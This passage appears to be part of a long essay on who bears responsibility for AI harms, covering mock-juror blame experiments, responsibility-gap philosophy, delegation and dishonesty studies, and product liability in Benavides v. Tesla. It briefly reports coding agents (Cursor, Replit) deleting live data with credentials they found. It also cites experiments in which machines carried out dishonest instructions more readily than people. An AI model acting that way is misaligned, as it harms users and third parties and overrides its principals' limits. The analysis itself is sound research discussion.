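Which figure is better depends on who should answer for the AI's share. If a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, every point of that share assigned to anyone else is a mistake, and 73% is the right figure. Nguyen and colleagues describe this view without fully endorsing it. The proportional measure treats the AI more like a bankrupt defendant, whose share American courts commonly divide among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Under that approach, the victim's share in the example rises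 from 10% to 12%, though the victim did nothing more. The 27% is better evidence that people favour the company when they reassign the blame, because it excludes people like B, who only kept everyone's relative shares the same.

Both percentages cover only the judgments that initially blamed the AI, a quarter of the total. Of all 389 judgments that passed the checks, about 18% had absolute leakage and 7% had proportional leakage. Some of the leaks were small, because a shift counted as leakage if it exceeded one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger. Nobody divided the fault a second time without the new instruction, so it is unclear how many participants would have changed their answers anyway.

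### From vignettes to real juries

Verdict forms don't list the AI as a party, so real jurors never give it a percentage of the fault that they later have to reassign. They might give its share to the company from the start, or not think of it as having one. Asking people to put a number on the AI's fault and then take it away could itself produce some of the leakage.

Vignettes also present as settled some facts that lawyers would dispute in court. In the deleted-data vignette, participants were told that the company could easily have made its AI ask before deleting files. In a real trial, the company's expert might testify that this would have made the product useless, and the victim's expert would disagree. The victim's lawyer could also explain at length that the AI is the company's product, which might keep much of the blame from shifting from the company to the AI.

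The mock jurors were also an unusual group. All had at least a bachelor's degree and experience with online studies, and they typically finished in about 48 minutes. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up, which real jurors can't do. Participants also decided alone. A real juror who assigned the company no blame because it "wasn't directly involved" would have to defend that view to the other jurors, who might change the juror's mind or come to agree.

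It is hard to predict which way real juries would differ. Nguyen and colleagues cite Valerie Hans's *Business on Trial* (2000), which found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also more suspicious of injured people. The higher standard would move the AI's share of the blame towards the company, and the suspicion would move it towards the victim.

The experiment is better evidence of which party people blame more than of how much more they blame it. Before dividing the fault, participants said whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. With the AI excluded, when participants said one party had more of the duty and ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave that party at least as much fault 84% of the time. But when they gave identical answers about two parties, the two shares were within ten points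 of each other only 37% of the time. A juror who assigns 40% of the fault could easily have assigned 25% or 55%, even though compensation often depends on the exact figure.

### Blame and payment

Deserving blame and having to pay are different kinds of responsibility, and onlookers may assign them to different parties. In another paper, *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Lima and colleagues asked people directly about payment. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more.

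Payment, unlike blame, has to compensate the victim and give somebody a reason to prevent the next accident. In the case of the deleted data, an onlooker could think that the restaurant owner did nothing very wrong, that the AI made a terrible choice, and that the company should pay most of the loss because it could have added an approval step and can insure against such losses. These opinions are consistent. An onlooker can also consistently call the AI a tool, blame it and expect its developer to pay. The participants who judged the driver may have done all three, but nobody asked them about payment.

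The mock jurors mostly kept their findings of fault separate from the money. In the last part of the experiment, they saw how their percentages would turn into compensation. Some were given rules with a threshold, so a small change in their percentages could decide whether the victim received anything, or whether one defendant might have to cover the other's share. These participants' answers crossed the threshold in 3.9% of judgments, compared with 2.3% among participants whose rules had no such threshold. Nearly all the crossings in the threshold group helped the victim, but there were only ten.

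One of the ten reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to receive compensation, and called this "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, the point at which the company could have to pay the user's share too. This participant justified the change by assuming a promise that wasn't in the story, and neither participant mentioned the money. A juror who thinks the user was mostly to blame but the company should pay can't say so on a form that only has room for percentages of fault. The juror can either report the percentages they believe and leave payment to the law, or change them until the company has to pay.

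## Whether calling AI a tool changes the user's moral responsibility

Onlookers' judgments show how people assign blame, but not whether they assign it fairly. Philosophers usually say that a person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and enough knowledge of what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and so doesn't deserve blame unless they had skipped years of services. If a nurse injects the wrong drug because its vial was mislabelled, the nurse lacks knowledge and is also blameless, unless they ignored an odd colour in the syringe.

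Calling an AI a tool gives the user no extra control over it. The word can change how much blame the user deserves only by showing what they knew about the AI before relying on it.

### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility, though it seems that someone should. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that an ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user, because it tells the user what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual of sorts. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that.

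Matthias thinks that machines that learn upset this arrangement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which requires knowing how it will behave.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it.
3. Neither its manufacturer nor its user can therefore predict what it will do in a particular situation.
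4. So neither has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
5. Nobody else has more control than they do.
6. For some harms, then, nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns the building's traffic patterns to cut waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but couldn't have predicted or prevented that wait.

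Unpredictability probably doesn't remove responsibility so easily. Matthias says that statistical predictions don't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform near their best doesn't guarantee that any particular lift will. But people are often responsible for risks they can predict only statistically. Someone who drives past a school at 100 miles an hour is responsible for the risk to the children, even though they can't know whether they will hit a child, or which one. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. The manufacturer would then be responsible for the sale rather than the half-hour wait, but that would still make the responsibility gap much narrower.

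The premise about learning also fits today's agents poorly. The model inside Cursor doesn't normally retrain itself while it works. Its choices are still hard to predict because nobody wrote the rules that produce them, so the argument probably doesn't need that premise.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, identifies a similar gap in responsibility by imagining an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and makes no targeting error. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

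Sparrow considers whether the designers, the commanding officer or the machine could be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, and rejects all three. The more independent the weapon is, the less its actions can be attributed to the people who built it or sent it out. An army could hold the officer responsible anyway, but the officer would then sometimes answer for things they couldn't control. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow adds that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

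This argument is hard to apply to Cursor, because it concerns machines with something like desires and values of their own. The premise about war doesn't carry over easily to business either. Sparrow thinks we owe it to our enemies that someone takes responsibility for killing them, but we don't owe anybody a person to blame for every lost booking. Matthias points out that when a Mars rover falls into a hole through nobody's fault, society bears the loss. A business might justifiably use an agent that will occasionally cause harm nobody deserves blame for, as long as somebody compensates the victims.

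### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes gaps in blame from other responsibility gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A car with automated driving crashes in a way that no one person could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their decision to the people it affects | A doctor can't tell a patient why the AI reached its diagnosis |
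| Public accountability | An official who can justify a decision to the public | A state allocates welfare benefits with private software, and the contractor can't or won't explain its mistakes |
| Active responsibility | Someone who sees preventing harm as their job and is able to do it | A manager looks only at the technical benefits of an AI product |

Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the culpability gap is older than AI, because large organisations have long spread decisions across so many people that nobody is clearly to blame. AI makes the gap worse by adding more parties and being hard to understand.

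The gap in active responsibility is the most relevant to people who call AI a tool because it opens before anything goes wrong. A user may assume that the developer has tested the AI thoroughly, while the developer assumes that the user will check its output, so each can sincerely believe that preventing errors is the other's job.

### Critics of the gap

Some critics accept that nobody may deserve blame for certain AI accidents but don't find this alarming. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept it for AI too, provided the risk is as low as technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the answer, since people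 still disagree about what reasonable care with AI is. Their complaint is fair, but it is a reason to agree on standards. Once standards exist, a company that ignores them will deserve blame in the usual way.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some responsibility gaps because delegating a tragic choice to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. This argument is easier to accept for a hospital that must choose between two dying patients than for a company that wants to avoid reading its own customs forms.

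Others deny that the gap exists. In a 2019 paper on killer robots, Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander decides whether to send it out, and can be responsible by virtue of being in command. An engineer who starts a coding agent is in a somewhat similar position. The comparison is imperfect because armies train soldiers for months, while the engineer may have only just installed the agent. The company that trained the agent may be more like its commander than the engineer is.

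Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology doesn't create a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that people can adapt to new kinds of machine. If blame doesn't fit a case, people can still demand an explanation or insist that somebody change how things are done.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener finds too many responsible people when AI causes harm, rather than too few. The paper's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck, having done nothing wrong. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be appalling if they shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with them. They owe the parents an explanation and some acknowledgement of their part in the death. Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. It applies to anyone who causes a harm they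 had a duty to guard against, whether or not they were at fault. If a self-driving lorry kills a pedestrian, its software engineers, safety testers and user may all be answerable in this way.

Kiener and Matthias could both be right about the same crash, because Kiener describes who must answer for it and Matthias describes who deserves blame. Having many answerable people also creates a practical problem, since each may tell a grieving family that someone else's part was more important.

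### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish worries about the opposite mistake, blaming someone who doesn't deserve it. She calls that person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and this person protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Both the pilots and the automation contributed to the crash. The pilots had little practice at flying by hand at that height because the autopilot normally did it, and its disconnection left them in control at a very bad moment.

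A responsibility gap can produce a moral crumple zone. When nobody clearly deserves blame, people may look for a scapegoat, a danger Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also mention. The easiest target is usually whoever handled the system last. A company that hires someone to approve 40 AI-written forms an hour may in effect be using that person as a crumple zone. Calling the AI the employee's tool makes the employee easier to blame.

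### "It is a tool, so the user did it"

The simplest argument for blaming the user goes like this:

1. A tool's effects depend on a person who chooses both the goal and the means.
2. AI is a tool.
3. The person using the AI therefore chose both the goal and the means.
4. That person is therefore responsible for the harm.

The argument works only if "tool" means the same thing in the first two premises. An AI that picks its own steps isn't a tool in the strict sense the first premise requires, whatever its user calls it. If "tool" just means something people use, AI is a tool, but the first premise is false, because people use taxis and solicitors without choosing the route or the legal arguments.

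Even with real tools, the user isn't always responsible. If the head flies off a hammer and breaks a window, the manufacturer may be to blame, or the neighbour who lent the hammer knowing that the head was loose. The user of an AI chose to give it the job, and whether that was wrong depends on what they knew and what else they could have done.

The argument is right that buying software doesn't cancel the buyer's duties. Giubilini argues in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that healthcare professionals have obligations that exist before anyone assesses the AI they use. A doctor owes the patient a careful diagnosis whether the AI is a tool, a colleague or an oracle. But that duty comes from being a doctor, so calling the AI a tool doesn't add to it.

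### The argument from admitted fallibility

A better argument treats the word "tool" as an admission. Jason Lemkin, whose database Replit's agent wiped, called Replit a tool "with flaws like every tool". Someone who says this knows that the AI makes mistakes. If they then act on its output unchecked when a mistake could hurt other people, they are knowingly taking a risk. Someone who sincerely believed that the AI was never wrong has only misjudged it. Most people think it is worse to risk other people's property knowingly than to fail to notice the risk, so the user who says "tool" seems to deserve more blame.

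A user who calls AI a tool may be admitting that it is fallible, but that admission is very general. Passengers know that lifts can fail, yet they don't inspect the cable before going up. A user who admits that the AI is fallible and skips a check that wasn't worth the effort has done nothing wrong. People who call AI a colleague can make the same admission, since colleagues make mistakes too.

The argument also has the problem that if admitting AI is fallible made users more blameworthy, they could protect themselves by never asking whether it makes mistakes. Someone who takes care not to find out is at least as bad as someone who knows. It is more plausible that the admission removes an excuse. A user who has called the AI fallible has the same duty to check as anyone else in their position, but can't claim afterwards that they had no idea it could be wrong.

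Automation bias gives the user a different excuse, because it weakens their control. Even trained people who know that AI is fallible miss errors in front of them. This is a good excuse for someone who reads the output and misses the mistake, but a much weaker one for someone who never opens the file.

The usual answer to such excuses is *tracing*, which means following blame back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at a junction, but they could have drunk less or left the car at home. Tracing requires that the person had control when they made the earlier choice, that they could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm it might lead to, and that it did lead to the harm. An engineer who switches off an agent's approval requests on Monday can't stop a nine-second deletion on Friday, but they could have left the requests on.

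Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice works less well when reliance grows gradually. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write 300 letters. They check the first 50 carefully, skim the next 100 and then stop reading. They may never have decided to stop, because each letter that needed no correction made the next check feel slightly less necessary. If a manager set a target that left no time for checking, the choice to rely on the AI was mostly the manager's, so tracing may lead to the manager instead of the user.

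Users can reply that the developer encouraged them to rely on the product. Developers promise safety in advertisements, chatbots answer confidently, and users can approve every future action with a single click. Kiener notes that the designers of a self-driving vehicle's interface decide how many alerts the driver might get, and so influence how attentive the driver is.

Encouragement to rely on an AI agent excuses the user only if it affected what they knew or could control. Users are misled about the risk if an advertisement wrongly says an agent can't access live data, but not if the product is just so pleasant to use that checking it feels like a chore. Blaming the developer also doesn't always mean blaming the user less. A barman who keeps serving a customer with car keys in their hand is to blame for what follows, but the customer is still responsible for driving drunk.

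The admission matters most here. Someone who said all along that the AI was a fallible tool can hardly claim that the marketing convinced them it was infallible. They could still have believed a more specific promise, for example that guardrails would stop any command that destroyed live data.

### Testing the arguments on four users

Suppose Ruth and Martin are bookkeepers who use the same AI to prepare payments from scanned invoices. Ruth calls it a tool and approves every payment unread. Martin calls it a colleague and compares every payment with the invoice. One day the AI swaps two digits in an account number, and each of them approves an $8,000 payment to a stranger, Ruth without reading it and Martin because he missed the error when he checked.

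Ruth deserves more blame than Martin because she took no care with her client's money. She would still deserve more if she had called the AI a "colleague" and he had called it a "tool", because blame depends heavily on whether they check the AI's work and hardly at all on what they call it.

Ruth might object that she would have missed the swapped digits too. If she is right, her carelessness didn't cause this loss, but she was still careless. Suppose the AI gets ten payments in every thousand wrong. If Martin catches eight of them and Ruth catches none, his clients suffer two bad payments per thousand and hers suffer ten.

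The words could matter in smaller ways. If Ruth had called the AI "a tool that makes mistakes", she couldn't claim she didn't know it might make one. If Martin called the AI his "colleague" in front of clients, they might think a person was preparing their payments, and misleading them would be a separate wrong.

**A user who could not have understood the output** is in a different position from either bookkeeper. Matthias describes an AI that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. A nurse at a rural clinic might tell a healthy patient that the AI has found cancer. The nurse can't read the image, so they are not to blame for missing the error, whatever they call the AI. They could still be to blame for what they did control, such as presenting the result as certain or not mentioning that a hospital could repeat the test.

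The programmers of this AI deliberately made it more likely to raise false alarms than to miss a cancer. Matthias concludes that they can't justly be responsible for a false alarm if the AI's limits are clearly known beforehand. Perhaps they don't deserve blame, since the trade-off seems sensible, but they chose it and can explain it, and they plausibly owe the patient that explanation. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that the people involved with opaque medical AI of this kind share responsibility. That would at least make it harder to turn the nurse into a moral crumple zone.

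The hardest case is an agent that picks a method nobody foresaw. Matthias imagines a robot dog that keeps adjusting its walk and learns that galloping saves battery. It gallops around the flat and injures a child. Neither the parents nor the manufacturer expected this, and Matthias wonders whether anybody is responsible.

Responsibility usually requires foreseeing the kind of harm, but not exactly how it happens. Hardly anyone would have predicted that the robot dog would start to gallop. But it was much easier to predict that a robot that experiments with its own movements might run into somebody, and the manufacturer could have limited its speed. Similarly, nobody at PocketOS foresaw that Cursor would take a token from an unrelated file and delete a volume, but people who work with such agents could foresee that one might misuse any powerful credentials it found. If people had to foresee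 exactly how the harm would happen, users and developers would be least responsible for harm caused by the most inventive agents.

It counts little against the user here that they called the AI a fallible tool. Calling a hammer fallible means accepting that its head might come loose, but it doesn't mean expecting the hammer to do something nobody asked for. If someone sincerely thought of Cursor as a tool in the strict sense, that is some evidence that they didn't expect it to choose its own means. Calling it a tool would then count slightly in their favour, unless they ought to have known better.

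### What delegation does to the person who delegates

The users so far wanted nothing worse than to save time. Some people also delegate to avoid feeling responsible for what they want done.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people a chance to make money by having a machine cheat for them. In one task, the machine could cheat by reporting a higher die roll than the real one. Some participants influenced the machine through honest or biased training data. Others gave it a general goal, such as putting profit or honesty first. Both arrangements let participants get dishonest reports without telling the machine exactly what to do, and requests for cheating rose under both, whether participants chose to delegate or had to.

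Participants in other experiments wrote their instructions in ordinary language. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), one told the AI to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

That participant could truthfully say that they never asked the AI to lie. But unlike the parents with the robot dog, they hoped the AI would use dishonest means, and they left the choice to it so that they wouldn't have to make it themselves. It is hard to see why being vague on purpose should reduce their blame, although onlookers who knew only that the AI had chosen the means might well blame them less.

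Köbis and colleagues also compared machines with human assistants. Participants did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions made the machines comply less often, but usually didn't stop them altogether. A user who replaces a human assistant with an AI may therefore lose someone who would have refused. Developers can partly make up for this by training their models to refuse, so they share responsibility when a model does not.

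In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman looked for the same kind of evasion in an experiment with no lying. Participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of participants chose it, and they gave significantly less money than those who did not. A control condition used a program that did the same job but wasn't an agent, to separate the effect of an AI from that of any computer.

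Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that involving the AI made selfishness feel less wrong. The difference in giving does not prove this by itself, because people who had already decided to keep most of the money may have been more likely to involve the AI. Other results fit the conclusion better. People who generally care more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT, as one would expect if they were trying to avoid guilt. People who assigned the AI more responsibility for the outcome were also more likely to involve it.

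ChatGPT only passed on a code in this experiment, so there is little reason to assign it any of the responsibility. Someone who really thinks of it as a tool shouldn't take much comfort from its involvement. Sincerely calling AI a tool might therefore make people behave slightly better when they use it, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Blaming the AI itself

If an AI could bear responsibility, it could fill the responsibility gap. The idea isn't absurd, because an AI agent meets both conditions of blame in a weak sense: it has information about its situation and selects one action from several. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow's view that a machine can't be a proper target of punishment. Punishing a robot might achieve some of the purposes of punishment. People could tell victims that what happened to them was wrong by publicly condemning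 the robot, and could stop it from happening again by retraining the robot.

But retraining looks more like repair than punishment, and a company can retrain its model without deciding that the model was guilty. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* describes self-driving cars and trading programs as agents that make morally significant decisions but lack the kind of agency that would justify holding them responsible. An AI also can't give victims what Kiener's lorry driver can give the child's parents. It can generate an apology, as Cursor did, but nobody has good evidence that the apology expresses regret or commits the AI to anything.

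Pope Leo XIV made a more practical objection when he addressed AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his main points. He said that "machines are tools, not persons", and warned that giving them legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave victims to confront "a faceless entity". Part of his case is that AI has no experiences and feels no joy or pain, but the warning doesn't depend on that, because a company could also use a conscious AI to avoid responsibility.

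A supporter of legal personhood could reply that companies are legal persons too, and people still blame executives. In principle, blaming an AI needn't reduce anybody else's blame, just as a burglar is no less guilty for having an accomplice. And if the law required each AI to have its own money or insurance, victims might get paid sooner. The reply is weaker in practice because an AI has only the money it is given, so its developer could give it too little and direct every victim to it. Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment also suggests that people who see an AI as responsible are more inclined to use it to avoid blame, which is roughly what the Pope fears.

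Pope Leo XIV's use of the word "tool" doesn't imply that the user is always to blame. In 2025, he did say that tools take much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who wield them, which seems to place responsibility on the user. But *The Pope Says It's Impossible to Call AI 'Morally Neutral'* (Welch, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he denied that AI is "morally neutral" and urged its developers to take responsibility. *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (AFP, 2026), a Japanese report on the October speech, summarises him as saying that the humans who develop AI agents should clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do. The five points that Marcus reproduces call for "clear mechanisms of accountability" and remedies for harm, but they don't divide the responsibility between developers and users.

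## Product liability when over-reliance is foreseeable

Someone injured by a product can often make the manufacturer pay without proving that anyone was at fault. They must show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This makes product liability attractive for harm caused by AI, where blame is hard to assign. But many AI products are safe only if users check the output, and research on automation bias suggests that many users won't check it well. Developers can usually foresee this. Courts have to decide whether developers must design their products for inattentive users or can simply tell users to pay attention.

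### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of defect, which a stepladder can illustrate:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked rung on one ladder.
- A *design defect* affects every unit. All the ladders tip over easily because the legs are too close together.
- A *warning defect* is a failure to tell people about a danger that isn't obvious. The ladder's feet slip on a common type of floor, and no label mentions it.

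A manufacturing defect is often the easiest to prove, because the injured person can compare the faulty product, such as a broken ladder, with a good one. This rarely helps with software, since every copy is normally the same. The victims of a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects. Judge Beth Bloom rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The victims had no evidence that the driver's copy of Autopilot differed from the version Tesla meant to build. Most claims about AI will therefore concern design or warnings.

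### How courts judge a design

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility test*, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

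Consumer expectations are a poor guide to whether a new technology is defective. Most people would expect a coding agent never to delete a live database by mistake, but perhaps no agent that can delete anything is that reliable. The risk-utility test at least compares the product with a design that could exist.

Suppose a coding agent wrongly tries to delete live data 1,000 times a year across all users, and each deletion would cost $20,000. The agent asks users to approve every deletion, and the developer assumes they will refuse 90% of the bad ones. The other 100 would cost $2 million. An injured customer's lawyer proposes a 48-hour delay before deletions become final, like the one Railway added after the PocketOS outage, and shows that users would reverse 95% of the remaining bad deletions in that time. If the developer's assumption is right, the delay would save $1.9 million a year.

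But suppose users refuse only 20% of the bad deletions. Then 800 go through, at a cost of $16 million, and the delay would save $15.2 million. If the delay costs $5 million a year in storage and inconvenience, it is worth adding given what users really do, but not on the developer's assumption. The result therefore depends on whether the court uses the share of errors users ought to catch or the share they actually catch.

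The doctrine of *foreseeable misuse* favours taking into account how people actually use a product. For example, chair makers should expect people to stand on chairs to change light bulbs. The doctrine has limits, because almost any product can injure someone who misuses it badly enough. Florida courts have repeatedly said that a manufacturer does not insure the public against every foreseeable accident.

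The victim's own carelessness can reduce the award. A user who loses $100,000 and is 30% at fault would typically recover $70,000. A bystander is usually not at fault, but in some places the user's fault still reduces what the manufacturer owes the bystander.

### Whether a warning is enough

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law that courts often follow. Its position on warnings has changed. In 1965 it allowed a seller to assume that people would read and obey a warning, so a product was not defective if it was safe for people who did. In 1998 it said that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design, and that a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a danger should do so instead of leaving a significant risk and warning people about it.

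Developers have a good argument for the older view. The user often knows things that the developer can't, such as which database is live or whether a patient is allergic to penicillin. If developers had to pay for the harm whenever users didn't check the AI's work, they would raise prices, and careful users would pay for the mistakes of careless ones. Developers might also remove useful functions or add so many approval requests that users stopped reading them. No developer can yet sell a general-purpose AI that is always right, so for many tasks the choice is between an AI that needs checking and no AI.

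The argument for the newer view is that the product itself helps cause the inattention. Drivers have little reason to look away from the road in a car without driver assistance, but users have a reason to stop checking an AI assistant once it has been right 99 times in a row. The hundredth answer arrives with the same confidence as the others, even when it is wrong. Training users doesn't solve this, since faulty advice lowered the scores even of doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The developer is also better placed to notice the problem, because each user sees only their own habits. Anthropic, for example, can see from its records how often people let Claude Code run without approvals.

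The newer view seems better when an affordable design would protect people who don't pay attention, as the 48-hour delay would. It is less clear what a developer should do when no such design exists. If an AI summarises long contracts and the only way to find an omission is to read the contract, a prominent warning may be the best available protection. That would still leave the question of whether the developer should sell the AI for that purpose at all.

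Adding an approval button may not protect a developer from liability. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects plaintiffs to argue that an agent is defective if it doesn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. If users approve nearly everything without reading it, a plaintiff could make almost the same argument about an agent that does require approval. The developer would then need evidence that the button prevents mistakes.

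### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known American verdict on over-reliance concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot could keep the car in its lane and a safe distance behind the car in front, but the driver had to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached about 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

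McGee described Autopilot much as many people describe AI. He testified that he knew it did not make the car self-driving and that he was responsible for driving safely, but he also thought of it as a "copilot" and expected it to avoid crashes. In three months the car had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car into Park and setting off again with Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

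The victims argued that Autopilot should have been designed to work only on roads it was suited to, monitor the driver's attention with a camera, and brake for hazards outside the lane. According to Tesla's manual, the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to decide the case in its favour before trial. At that stage a judge must read disputed evidence in favour of the other side, so the June 2025 order did not settle what happened. But it did allow a jury to treat foreseeable over-reliance as part of a design defect. The jury could find that McGee's carelessness was not the only legal cause of the crash, that Autopilot's design had encouraged drivers to become complacent, and that McGee would probably have paid more attention without it.

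Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn anyone about the obvious danger of driving without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and the jury had to consider whether that danger was obvious and whether McGee already knew about it. A driver can accept responsibility for a car and still believe that Autopilot is able to avoid a collision.

The messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. They did not mention injury or death, so Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings. A line under a chatbot telling people to check important information may have the same weakness. The owner's manual did mention death, but McGee hadn't read it. In Florida, that would normally defeat a claim that the manual's warnings were inadequate. Bloom still left that claim to the jury because the victims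 also argued that the electronic manual was too hard to find and use.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). It assigned the other 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the victims. The jury put Angulo's damages at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Tesla also owed Benavides's estate $19.5 million, according to Insurance Journal (2026), bringing its total compensation to $42.6 million.

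The jury's $243 million award included $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant and go beyond the victim's loss. Before the trial, Bloom had ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla recklessly disregarded human life "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit", Fortune (2025) reported. The 33% finding reduced the compensation but not the punitive damages.

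Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla (2025) argued for a lower limit, equal to the compensation, in the motion that Bloom rejected. The table shows what Tesla would pay under each outcome if the compensation stayed the same.

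| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Limit of three times the compensation | $42.6m | $127.8m | $170.4m |
| Limit equal to the compensation | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.2m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That isn't a strong objection, because a company can be less responsible for an accident than the driver and still have behaved terribly. A better objection is that Florida requires wrongdoing comparable to manslaughter for punitive damages. According to Tesla, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages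 in 2025 on nearly identical evidence about Autopilot.

Tesla's main argument on liability is that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. This matters because Florida law judges a design by the knowledge and technology of its time. The argument is persuasive about braking for a vehicle parked off the road, but less so about keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads. Autopilot already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so the car could to some extent tell highways from other roads. Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road.

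Causation is the weakest part of the victims' case. People drop phones in ordinary cars too, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. One of the victims' own experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that nobody could know for certain whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. The victims only had to show that a defect probably contributed, but their case required the jury to infer what a distracted driver was thinking.

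The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other business groups, makes the best general case against the verdict. It argues that Tesla might have reduced its liability by selling a car with no driver assistance. Suppose an assistance system prevents 100 deaths a year and causes ten through over-reliance. Its manufacturer might have to pay for the ten, but would earn nothing for preventing the 100 beyond what buyers will pay extra for a safer car. Buyers care about their own safety, but may pay little extra to protect people standing beside the road.

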